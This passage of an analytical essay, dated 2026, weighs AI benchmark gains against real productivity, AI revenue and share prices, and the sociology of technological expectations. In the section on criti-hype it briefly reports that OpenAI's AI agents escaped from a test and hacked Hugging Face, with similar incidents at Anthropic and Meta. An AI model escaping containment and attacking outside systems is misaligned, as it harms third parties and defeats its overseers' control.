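Programming is a good place to look for the gap because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If both figures applied to the same programmers, Amdahl's law would explain the difference if coding made up about 36 percent of the work behind a release, which is believable. But 180 percent is the top of a range, and AI may also write more code than a person would for the same job, which would raise activity without speeding up releases.

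Downloads did not rise to match either. Even a finished program is worth little until somebody has a use for it, and AI that writes code does not give people more time to use apps.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was probably not junk. It's less clear how much of it was useful, because developers who know their employer is counting pull requests can split one change into two, and a pointless change may not be reversed if it does no harm.

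People also have to review this code. METR (2025) gave an AI agent a small set of real programming tasks and found that its work often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a company that can't tell which changes are good without reading them is still limited by how fast its reviewers work.

OpenAI's researchers have access to the company's best agents and strong reasons to use them. By mid-August 2026, their agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a human worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that this produced 3.1 times as much science.

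By October the figure was 5.7, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, discusses the charts in OpenAI's November report. Researchers' use of AI had risen about tenfold since July and lines of code about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This is roughly what you would expect from the bottleneck argument, since an experiment needs scarce chips as well as code. Research may still have sped up, because researchers with better tools might run the same number of experiments but choose them more wisely.

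### Twelve minutes or 27 hours?

Ramez Naam, a futurist who predicted early that solar power would become cheap, made a sceptical case about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Two months later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared the time horizons that benchmarks imply with data on how agents perform in real research at OpenAI and Google.

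Naam relied on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for the benchmark side. The ECI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR has measured time horizons for some models that also have an ECI score, so the relation between the two gives an estimated horizon for models METR has not measured. He then compared these estimates with the length of task that agents inside each company completed 80 percent of the time.

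| Time horizon at 80 percent success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from ECI for the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| In the *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimated from ECI for the best model on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies that agents could reliably do tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The first row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same model on both sides. The best model in September may have come from another company, and one objection from Naam's critics is that Anthropic may simply be far ahead.

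Even the first row compares task times measured in different ways. METR mostly times people doing the tasks, while OpenAI, in its September report, used an AI system to estimate how long each task would have taken a human. METR's testers are also new to the material, so they may need a day for something that an employee who knows the project does in an hour. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an employee, the same task will look much shorter in its data, and the gap will look wider than it is.

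Errors in METR's timings are too small to explain it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the timings and found that a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would still leave OpenAI's ratio at about 14.

The 80 percent success threshold is more of a problem. METR (2026) warns that its 80 percent figures are not fully independent of its 50 percent figures. METR fits one curve with two adjustable numbers to all of a model's results, so better results on very long tasks can lower the estimated horizon at 80 percent.

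On the companies' side, some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible, because the instructions are wrong or the idea doesn't work. If 15 percent are impossible, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, which it may manage only on very short tasks. If 20 percent are impossible, even a perfect agent only just reaches 80 percent. Naam's critics raised this too, and it seems the most serious problem with his match, because a fairly small share of impossible tasks could shorten the internal horizon enormously.

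A gap of some size is still very likely, and METR had told people to expect one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work, because the test tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. Naam is right about people who read the chart as a forecast of when AI will replace employees, but it's less clear that the chart itself is wrong.

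The agents are also more capable than the twelve-minute figure implies. The Rundown AI reports that in October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. An agent that fails half the time can be very useful to someone who can spot the failures quickly. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents.

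AI agents' success varied a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks suggest. This is harder to interpret because the tasks changed. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them vaguer and harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also have learned which tasks not to delegate, which would exaggerate it.

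METR has since tried to make its tests more like real research, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on the new version. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an added task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Kapoor welcomed the change and said he wasn't surprised. Ten days earlier, he had written of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked work and on open-ended work.

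### Record revenue and falling shares

AI revenue has grown faster than the normal-technology argument might suggest. The leading AI companies' revenue has exceeded forecasts, and OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in more than $100 billion a year. Businesses don't usually spend that much on something they have no use for. But a firm can buy thousands of subscriptions without changing how it works, so revenue is a much better measure of adoption than of the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor think will take so long. Revenue also isn't profit, since the companies have to pay for chips, electricity and very high salaries.

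Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes the listing as the largest on record. The company sold about $81 billion of shares, and the price on the first evening valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. Its revenue in September was running at about $65 billion a year, so investors were paying about $27 for each dollar of annual revenue. Even with a 30 percent profit margin, the company would need about 90 years at that revenue to earn back its price, so buyers were clearly counting on much more growth. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it.

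Other investors had become nervous before the listing. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

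The Bank of England warned later that month about the borrowing behind the boom. Reuters reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the chip maker's chips. Both companies look healthy while this continues, but trouble at one quickly spreads to the other. The Bank also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures.

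In the same two months, OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Shares can fall while ability rises because a share price depends on when profits will arrive and who will get them, as well as on whether the technology works. For investors who want a return of 10 percent a year, profits that come five years later than expected are worth 38 percent less today. A delay of 16 months would justify a fall of about 12 percent. An investor who believed every claim about what AI can do would still have had good reason to sell if they also accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how slowly organisations change.

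If several companies offer equally good models, competition can push prices down until customers keep most of the benefit. That would be ruinous for a company that borrowed heavily to build data centres. Similarly, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of people using the internet kept growing.

A crash in AI shares would be good evidence that investors had paid too much, but weak evidence about what the systems can do. High share prices are equally weak evidence that the technology works. A crash could still slow progress by cutting off the money for chips.

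### Could the lag disappear?

oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual effects at first would not make AI a normal technology. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, but AI may be able to review code as well as write it, and then help a company reorganise. If so, each bottleneck would last only until a model learned to do that job too. Past technologies offer no good precedent for this, which weakens any forecast based on them. But some delays have little to do with a lack of intelligence. A cancer trial has to wait to see how long patients live, and Medicare will require a doctor's final reading of a scan until the rule changes.

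AI research might be the exception, because it doesn't have to wait for patients and the people who build the tools also use them. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

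Amdahl's law gives a rough check. To make research 1.9 times as fast, agents would have to take over at least 47 percent of the work, even if they did their part instantly. Anthropic's own estimate, which relies partly on ratings by Claude, is that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August. That share alone could make the work at most 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, and use had probably grown by October, so METR's explanation remains possible, but it requires a lot of help beyond the tasks Claude handles mostly by itself.

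Ordinary improvements in training could have produced the same jump. METR's separate analysis of OpenAI's data also showed an acceleration in how well models predict text. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may have failed for two years to scale up this part of its training, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that METR should have ruled it out first.

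nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, later added a similar argument about Anthropic. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using trial and error to train models to reason at length before answering. Agents were far too weak then to have been the cause. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in late 2025, so it may simply have got the same benefit later. More data could separate the two explanations. If AI is speeding up its own development, each model should help bring the next one sooner, and the line on the chart should keep getting steeper. A better training method would bend it once, and nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's line was roughly straight after 2024.

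## Can the sociology of expectations explain promises that came true?

Whatever sped up AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, neither company could have managed it without huge numbers of chips. Investors paid for the chips because they believed promises about what AI would do. The sociology of expectations is good at explaining how people come to believe such promises. It is less clear that it can explain why the models then improved. The objection runs like this:

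1. Sociologists of expectations mostly study promises that ended in disappointment.
2. Their concepts explain how a promise wins money, allies and time.
3. Technologies can win similar support and still turn out very differently, because some of them work and others do not.
4. Therefore, the field has no account of why some promises come true.

The claim about disappointments is only partly right. The Expectations Network describes early hypes as often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes", and none of its five listed areas of interest concerns promises that were kept. But two of the three cases in Van Lente's 1993 thesis look like successes today. Membranes are ordinary industrial equipment, and high-definition television is standard, though it uses digital signals instead of the analogue systems that Japan and Europe were promoting around 1990. In 2003 Brown and Michael wrote of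 "ferocious debates" about whether clinical biotechnology, including genetic therapies, would deliver what had been promised. Regulators have since approved several gene therapies, including one for sickle cell disease. A sociologist who chooses a field because it is currently disappointing people may therefore be studying one that will succeed later.

Few people would dispute that the field's concepts explain support, but support explains little about results. Two programmes of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry illustrate this problem. From 1976 to 1979 the ministry brought five electronics companies together to improve chip manufacturing. According to Mollick (2006), the government paid $250 million, or 40 percent of the cost, and by 1983 Japanese companies controlled three-quarters of the world market for DRAM, the main type of memory chip. In 1982 the ministry started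 the Fifth Generation computer project with many of the same companies. It ran for ten years without producing the intelligent machines its supporters had hoped for, or much of a market for the special computers its engineers built.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the Fifth Generation project was far more ambitious. But the ministry came to back both programmes in much the same way, so the history of its support can't explain why only one met its goal. The chip makers were refining processes that already worked, while the Fifth Generation engineers were betting on an approach to AI that didn't produce the results they expected.

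### The symmetry principle

Defenders of the field can answer that it was never meant to separate true promises from false ones. They can cite the symmetry principle, which holds that true and false beliefs should be given the same kinds of explanation. David Bloor of the University of Edinburgh set it out in 1976 as part of his "strong programme" for the sociology of knowledge. According to *MacKenzie's Engine* (Healy, 2006), the programme's supporters criticised earlier sociologists for accepting that their job was only to explain the mistakes and irrational episodes in the history of science. By this standard, the field should study promises that came true as well as those that failed.

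The principle is useful for AI. In late 2019 Jerome Pesenti of Facebook thought that nobody would pay for much larger experiments, while OpenAI was preparing to train GPT-3. A symmetrical account explains both views by the evidence and the money available. It doesn't attribute OpenAI's view only to evidence and Pesenti's only to his budget because GPT-3 later succeeded. Both had seen results improve with more computing power. Pesenti's company had many other uses for its money, whereas OpenAI had received $1 billion from Microsoft that July, largely to pay for computing, so each view made sense for the people who held it. The success of GPT-3 can't explain why OpenAI expected it, because nobody had yet trained a language model that large. Earlier experiments can be part of the explanation, since Bloor allowed for causes of belief besides social ones.

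But this rule is about beliefs. Suppose two engineers from the same college each design a bridge, and each is sure that it will stand. Their training and professional pride may explain both beliefs equally well. If one bridge falls down, an explanation of the collapse has to include the steel. Similarly, a symmetrical history can explain why OpenAI expected larger models to be better without explaining why they were.

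### Prophecies that make themselves true

A stronger reply is that believing something can sometimes make it true. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it can't pay its debts. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He warned that it creates a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start.

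Merton thought self-fulfilling prophecies occurred only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Predictions about language models can be partly self-fulfilling, because people decide whether to build a model but not how well a given design will learn.

Financial markets are much closer to the bank. An option is a contract that lets its holder buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price. In 1973 economists published a formula for what options should cost, and an options exchange opened in Chicago. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) argues that the formula succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, and because traders used it to find prices that were out of line, rather than because it had discovered an existing pattern. If the formula gave $5 and an option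 cost $6, traders who trusted the formula would sell the option, pushing its price down towards $5.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists this kind of performativity among several rediscoveries of Merton's idea, along with Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect". Disbelief can have a similar effect. *Physics and Finance* points out that people who reject the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what is known, probably make it more true, because they look for bargains and buy them until they disappear.

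*Physics and Finance* also borrows a distinction from the sociologist Barry Barnes between natural-kind and social-kind terms. Roughly, a piece of metal is gold whatever anyone thinks of it, while a piece of paper is money only because people treat it as money. An AI model's error rate on a fixed set of questions is much more like gold. The market value of the company that owns the model is more like money, since it can rise simply because people expect it to. Self-fulfilling belief therefore explains AI share prices better than it explains AI capability. Deployment is somewhere in between, since offices may adopt a program partly because they hear that everyone else is doing so.

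Using a theory can also make it less true. Some investors in the 1980s used option theory for "portfolio insurance", which meant selling more shares as prices fell. This probably worsened the crash of October 1987, and the original formula has fitted option prices less well since then. MacKenzie calls such effects counterperformativity. *Pomo Periscope VI*, a 2006 post on the blog Organizations and Markets, objects that the word conveniently protects the theory of performativity, because a successful prediction can be explained by people making it true and a failed one by counterperformativity.

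That complaint is unfair because the word does not cover every failure. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, use it only where people's use of a model actively undermines the model's own assumptions. Watson's bad advice about cancer would not count, because doctors' faith in Watson did not make the advice bad. Anyone who uses the word therefore has to show how using the model caused the failure. The blog post also argues that theories can change reality only within limits, which is harder to answer. How well self-fulfilling belief explains a kept promise depends on where those limits are.

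### Membranes and microchips

The best example of a kept promise in the literature on the sociology of expectations is membrane technology. Van Lente returned to it in 1998 with Arie Rip, who called the hype cycle a folk theory. They describe how promoters grouped several separate techniques under the name "membrane technology" and presented it as a field with a great future. At first this field existed mainly in speeches and policy documents. Then governments and companies set up programmes for it, researchers began to think of themselves as membrane specialists, and it became a working field.

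This explains very well how scattered researchers became a funded community, but it explains less about why the membranes worked. To get fresh water from seawater, a pump has to push the seawater against a membrane at more than about 27 times atmospheric pressure, and enthusiasm can't lower that figure. The membrane has to survive the pressure, hold back the salt and still let water through quickly. Researchers in Los Angeles made the first practical membrane of this kind around 1960. The later promoters were therefore making promises about something that already worked on a small scale, which gave them a big advantage over the promoters of pig organs.

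In *Technology as prospective ontology*, Rip comes close to admitting this gap. He describes technology as "configurations that work (precariously)" and embody expectations about further development. Expectations can explain why people put a configuration together and what they try next, but not why it works.

Moore's law, the most famous supposed self-fulfilling prophecy in technology, has a better-documented history. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, drew a five-point graph showing that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. He predicted, quite accurately, that the number would reach 65,000 by 1975.

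Mollick shows that the law's perfect record is partly due to later changes. In 1975 Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by about 1980. The slowdown came almost immediately, so he got the number of components wrong even though he was right about the new rate. In 1977 his partner Robert Noyce reprinted Moore's graph in two popular articles without explaining that it left out less complex chips. It showed no chips from 1965 to 1968, when the industry's products fell below the line. People later applied the law to processor speed too. Many now say the doubling time is 18 months, but nobody Mollick spoke to could say where that number came from.

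There was still a real trend. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. Belief in Moore's law probably had very little to do with this at first. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his 1975 forecast. By then, chips had already followed the first version of the law for ten years.

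Belief in Moore's law mattered more later. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) explains that Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up roadmaps that fixed the direction and timing of new technology. Suppose one company makes machines for printing circuits and another makes the chemicals those machines need. Neither wants to spend years on a product that will be useless until the other is ready. If both believe in the same date, both can start work. Belief in a forecast can therefore make it more accurate, even if the forecast wasn't false to begin with.

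Mollick puts more weight on competition. Around 1980, American companies tried to get ahead by building advanced features into their new 64K memory chips and ran into delays. In earlier years, such delays would have postponed the whole generation of chips. But Japanese companies had upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. From then on, a company that fell behind the usual pace lost customers whether or not it believed in Moore's law.

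Moore's law also depended on physics. Bits&Chips recounts how the physicist Carver Mead showed that transistors would work better as they got smaller, although many people had assumed they would work worse. Mead later said that the law depended on people believing in a future and being willing to work for it, but that willingness would have achieved little if he had been wrong about small transistors. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* also concludes that physics and belief both matter, since materials limit how fast engineers can learn to shrink circuits and public statements influence the pace. Belief had its limits at Intel, which had promoted the law harder than anyone but still delivered its "10-nanometre" chips in volume about three years late, in 2019.

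### What the scaling laws promised

The closest thing to Moore's law in AI is a set of formulas known as scaling laws. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's "loss" falls in a regular way as its makers use more computing power to train it. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the log score used in forecasting tournaments with the sign reversed, averaged over many small pieces of text, so a lower loss is better. The relation was roughly

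L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a constant that the researchers estimated from their experiments. A formula of this shape is called a power law. With ten times the computing power, the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so it falls by 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computing power, or about a million times as much. Progress is therefore steady but increasingly expensive. The formula also assumes that the model is the right size and that there is enough text to train it on. The researchers expected the curve to flatten eventually, because nobody could predict text perfectly.

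This promise was unusually exact. It summarised experiments covering more than a millionfold range of computing power, and any company with enough chips could test it. GPT-3, which OpenAI described four months later, extended the range about a hundredfold and stayed close to the curve. For GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

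This gave companies a good reason to buy chips, because they could estimate beforehand how much a larger training run would reduce the loss. The larger runs then produced the predicted gains, which made the next purchase easier to justify. Scaling laws did not cause the spending by themselves. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI six months before Kaplan and his colleagues published, and ChatGPT's popularity probably attracted more investors than the scaling laws did.

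The scaling laws also differ from Moore's law in that they gave no date. Moore set a date and left engineers free to meet it however they could, while the OpenAI researchers predicted what a company would get if it used a certain amount of computing power in a certain way.

### What belief contributed, and what the models contributed

This difference makes it easier to separate the two contributions. Belief influences how soon companies buy the computing power. Suppose a laboratory wants to use 1,000 times as much as it does now. It will get there in three years if enthusiastic investors pay for a tenfold increase every year, but will need about ten if cautious investors pay for only a doubling.

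What the laboratory gets for its money depends on the exponent in the formula, which the researchers had to measure.

| Exponent | Fall in loss from 1,000 times the computing power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 (the measured value) | 29% |
| 0.01 | 7% |
| 0 | None |

Investors could have believed the same things and spent the same money in all three cases. In the last case, they would have spent it on electricity and ended up with only a famous failure. Sociologists could then have used OpenAI as an excellent case study of hype, with hardly any changes to their account of how it won support.

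The scaling law itself was not a self-fulfilling prophecy. "If you use ten times the computing power, the loss will fall by 11 percent" was about as true whether or not people believed it. But a prediction with a date, such as "language models will pass professional exams by 2023", could come true only if somebody paid for the training.

Pesenti's prediction about costs was closer to the rumor that ruins Merton's bank, because what a company can afford depends partly on what its managers and investors expect in return. If everyone had believed him in 2019, companies would have stopped building larger models, progress would have slowed, and the slowdown would have seemed to prove him right. The sociology of expectations explains this possibility well.

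A mistake in the early scaling laws is the best evidence that belief could not change how the models behaved. The results from Kaplan and his colleagues implied that a company with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Other laboratories built their models along similar lines. Microsoft and Nvidia made one three times the size of GPT-3 and trained it on slightly less text.

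In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind reported that this advice was wrong, and that the model and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. They tested the new rule with a model called Chinchilla. It was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, used more than four times as much text, and took about the same computing power to train. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. (This was also the score that surprised the Hypermind forecasters that June.)

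For two years, much of the industry followed a mistaken rule and spent a lot of money on it. The rule even seemed to work, since the companies with the most computing power were also building the largest models. But the spending never made the rule true, whereas option prices might well have moved towards a mistaken formula if traders had put as much money behind it.

Funding can't produce a result that the method does not allow, but it can support a search for better methods. IBM spent billions of dollars on Watson Health, so a shortage of funds was clearly not Watson's main problem. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the rule behind Chinchilla, which showed that companies had been scaling their models badly. DeepMind could afford those experiments because people already believed in scaling and expected large language models to be valuable.

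### Results that nobody promised

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but most people care about what the model can do, and nobody could have worked that out from the formula alone. So some of the most important results of the period were ones that nobody had promised.

An early example is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI's researchers removed web pages in other languages from its training text, but it could still translate some French into English. It translated badly, scoring about a third as high as the best program that had learned without translated examples, but the researchers wrote that they were surprised it could translate at all. When they checked the training text, they found that about one part in 4,000 was in French, mostly scattered through English pages.

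| | Delivered | Not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | Lower loss from more computing power | Reliable advice on cancer treatment from Watson |
| Not promised | Some translation from French by GPT-2 | Explanations from AlphaGo, in words, of its own moves |

Sociologists of expectations usually study cases like Watson, and they can explain why hospitals bought it. They can also explain much of the spending behind the scaling laws. AlphaGo's silence is one of endless things that nobody promised and no machine did, but such cases matter for judging whether promises make any difference. Suppose 15 of 20 heavily promoted technologies failed, as did 180 of 200 similar technologies without promoters. Promotion went along with success, since the failure rate was 75 percent with promoters and 90 percent without them. A sociologist who studied only the promoted technologies might conclude that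 promoters shouldn't be believed.

GPT-2's translation is the hardest of the four cases for the theory to explain. A sociologist of expectations usually starts with a promise and follows what people do to meet it, but nobody had promised that GPT-2 would translate. No funder had asked for translation, the researchers had discarded most of the text that would have helped, and nobody would have been disappointed if the model had been unable to translate French.

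A defender could reply that OpenAI existed only because of a much larger promise. Its founders announced in 2015 that they would work towards AI with general abilities, and supporters pledged $1 billion. That promise explains why researchers had a laboratory where they could train a model and see what it learned. But it covered translation, poetry, arithmetic and everything else, so it can't explain why GPT-2 picked up some French and remained poor at arithmetic. Explaining that requires looking at the training text and at what the network could learn from it.

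The theory becomes useful again once people know about a result. After GPT-3 did many tasks from a few examples, companies began to promise products that relied on this ability, and those promises attracted money and became deadlines, as the theory describes.

It is hard to be certain that nobody promised something. Some researchers had argued for years that predicting text very well would require many other skills, and somebody may have mentioned translation in a seminar. But a vague suggestion that attracts no money does not explain much.

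### Does the theory need repair?

One possible answer is that the theory is neutral about truth and needs no repair. Brown and Michael wanted to study what people do with a forecast, whether or not it comes true, which is a good subject. A historian can explain why investors gave OpenAI money in 2019 without knowing what happened in 2023, and the explanation may be better without that knowledge.

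However, scholars of expectations seldom stay neutral about whether a technology works. The Expectations Network compares hypes with outcomes. Ballatore and Natale expect hopes for strong AI to end in disappointment, although they are agnostic about whether it is possible. Both involve claims about what technology can or will do. Scholars who set aside the question of whether a technology works can't then use its history to predict that it won't.

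Another answer is that the theory is fine but its users need to choose their cases better. They could list the promises made in a given year, before anyone knew the results, and follow all of them. This would correct the impression that promises nearly always fail, and it would take little effort. It would still not explain why one promise on the list came true and another did not. Japan's chip programme and its Fifth Generation project would both be on such a list, and they would still look just as similar in how they won support. The list would also miss GPT-2's ability to translate, because nobody had promised it.

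Sociologists of expectations therefore also need some account of technical success, at least when they want to explain why a promise came true. In each case, they can ask what would have happened if people had believed the same things but the material had behaved differently. This doesn't require a general theory of why machines work, which probably doesn't exist. The question is easy to answer for the scaling laws because the exponent is a number. For membranes or memory chips, sociologists would need help from engineers, and the answer would be rougher.

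Histories of science used to explain accepted theories by saying they were true, and mistaken ones by social causes. Followers of Bloor reasonably worry that sociologists could easily return to that habit if they say deep learning succeeded because it worked, which would also be an empty explanation. Sociologists can avoid this by naming a property that somebody could measure without knowing who won, and by using the same kind of property to explain failures. When Moore revised his law in 1975, he and others in the industry expected a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to be on sale within a few years. The companies developing it had money and confidence, but the chips failed because natural background radiation interfered with them.

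## Do critics of AI repeat its promoters' claims?

Anyone who warns that a technology is dangerous also has to say whether it works. For example, a critic who says an advertising system controls people's behaviour is making a claim about what software can do, and the main evidence for that claim often comes from the company selling the system.

In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, gave the name "criti-hype" to criticism that takes promoters' claims about a technology's power as true and bases its alarm on them. He complained that such critics seem to "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes".

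### Vinsel's argument

Two of his examples concern social media. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School argued that companies such as Google and Facebook know enough about people to predict and, increasingly, steer their behavior. The Netflix film *The Social Dilemma* (2020) makes a similar case through interviews with former technology employees. It also has actors play an algorithm that manipulates a teenage boy.

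Suppose an advertising firm tells a shoe maker that its software can make people buy shoes they don't want, though nobody has tested this. A critic believes the claim and writes a book about mind control. The shoe maker reads the book and concludes that the software must be very good, so the critic has helped the firm make a sale. Meanwhile, the critic has written nothing about the people who pack the shoes in a warehouse.

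Vinsel objected that there was little evidence for the powers these critics feared. Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google, had just argued in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that online advertising was worth much less than its buyers thought, because people ignore many ads and never see others. Earlier experiments had suggested the same. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported that when eBay stopped paying for ads on searches for its own name, 99.5 percent of the lost clicks came back through the free search results. A new company might gain much more from such ads than eBay, which was already famous, but even that would fall far short of control over people's behaviour.

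In 2024 Vinsel also complained about how researchers choose their topics. He said that academics who claim to care about suffering often study "barely existing" technologies, new products that hardly anyone uses. The education researcher Neil Selwyn summarises this complaint in *Start Where the Pain Is*, a post on Critical Studies of Education & Technology. Selwyn thinks that such topics bring citations, book contracts and grants. He admits being tempted to criticise headbands that read pupils' brain activity, although hardly any schools have bought them, while students struggle every day with bad university software.

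Vinsel would start from people's troubles and then ask what part technology plays in them. He praises Julia Ticona, who recruited low-paid workers in places such as phone shops and petrol stations and learned how mobile phones fitted into their working lives.

This complaint about priorities holds whether or not the new technology works, but it weakens as more people use the technology, so it now applies less well to chatbots. In 2026, a researcher who started from the troubles of teenagers or call-centre workers might well end up studying chatbots. But Vinsel's point about numbers still matters. *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, an essay from 4S, the main scholarly society for science and technology studies, says that about a quarter of the field's researchers now work on AI, and asks whether the subject deserves so much of their labour.

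### Who gains from a warning?

People soon used Vinsel's word against those who fear AI. In February 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended the essay on Twitter. When Vinsel appeared on a Vice podcast, the introduction included a joke about AI that fires nuclear weapons or turns everyone into paperclips, and a remark that people predict ruin "when they're selling something".

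The AI Now Institute, a research centre that Vinsel had given as an example of criti-hype, later made a related argument of its own in *The AGI Mythology*. The institute says that talk of artificial general intelligence makes the technology seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems people already use.

The charge became much more prominent after July 2026, when OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives.

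Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), thinks such warnings help the companies. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) quotes her saying that technology leaders market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable they are. She accuses them of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to restrain it.

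In *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, Gebru says that a chief executive who worries aloud about a model's power is also telling the government that rivals shouldn't have it. In her account, the government then trusts the worried company to police itself. She saw this happening on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of several companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, a ceremony she called a performance.

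Other writers say that talk of AI's power attracts money or distracts from other problems. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, argues that stories about AI's unprecedented power create "the kind of awe that gets funding". Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks such stories hide a deadlier problem, the collapse of American regulators. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay from the magazine *Noema* on how such talk turns questions about workers and corporate accountability into abstract puzzles.

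Companies do seem to gain something from these warnings, but the evidence is mixed. *Los líderes de Silicon Valley quieren que dejemos de temer* (Parolari, 2026) describes an industry campaign to make AI seem ordinary and friendly through emotional advertisements and television interviews, including one with Sam Altman on *The Tonight Show*. Companies that thought fear was good for business would have little reason to pay for this. They might want investors to be awed and customers to be relaxed, but then anyone defending the theory would have to explain which audience each warning is for.

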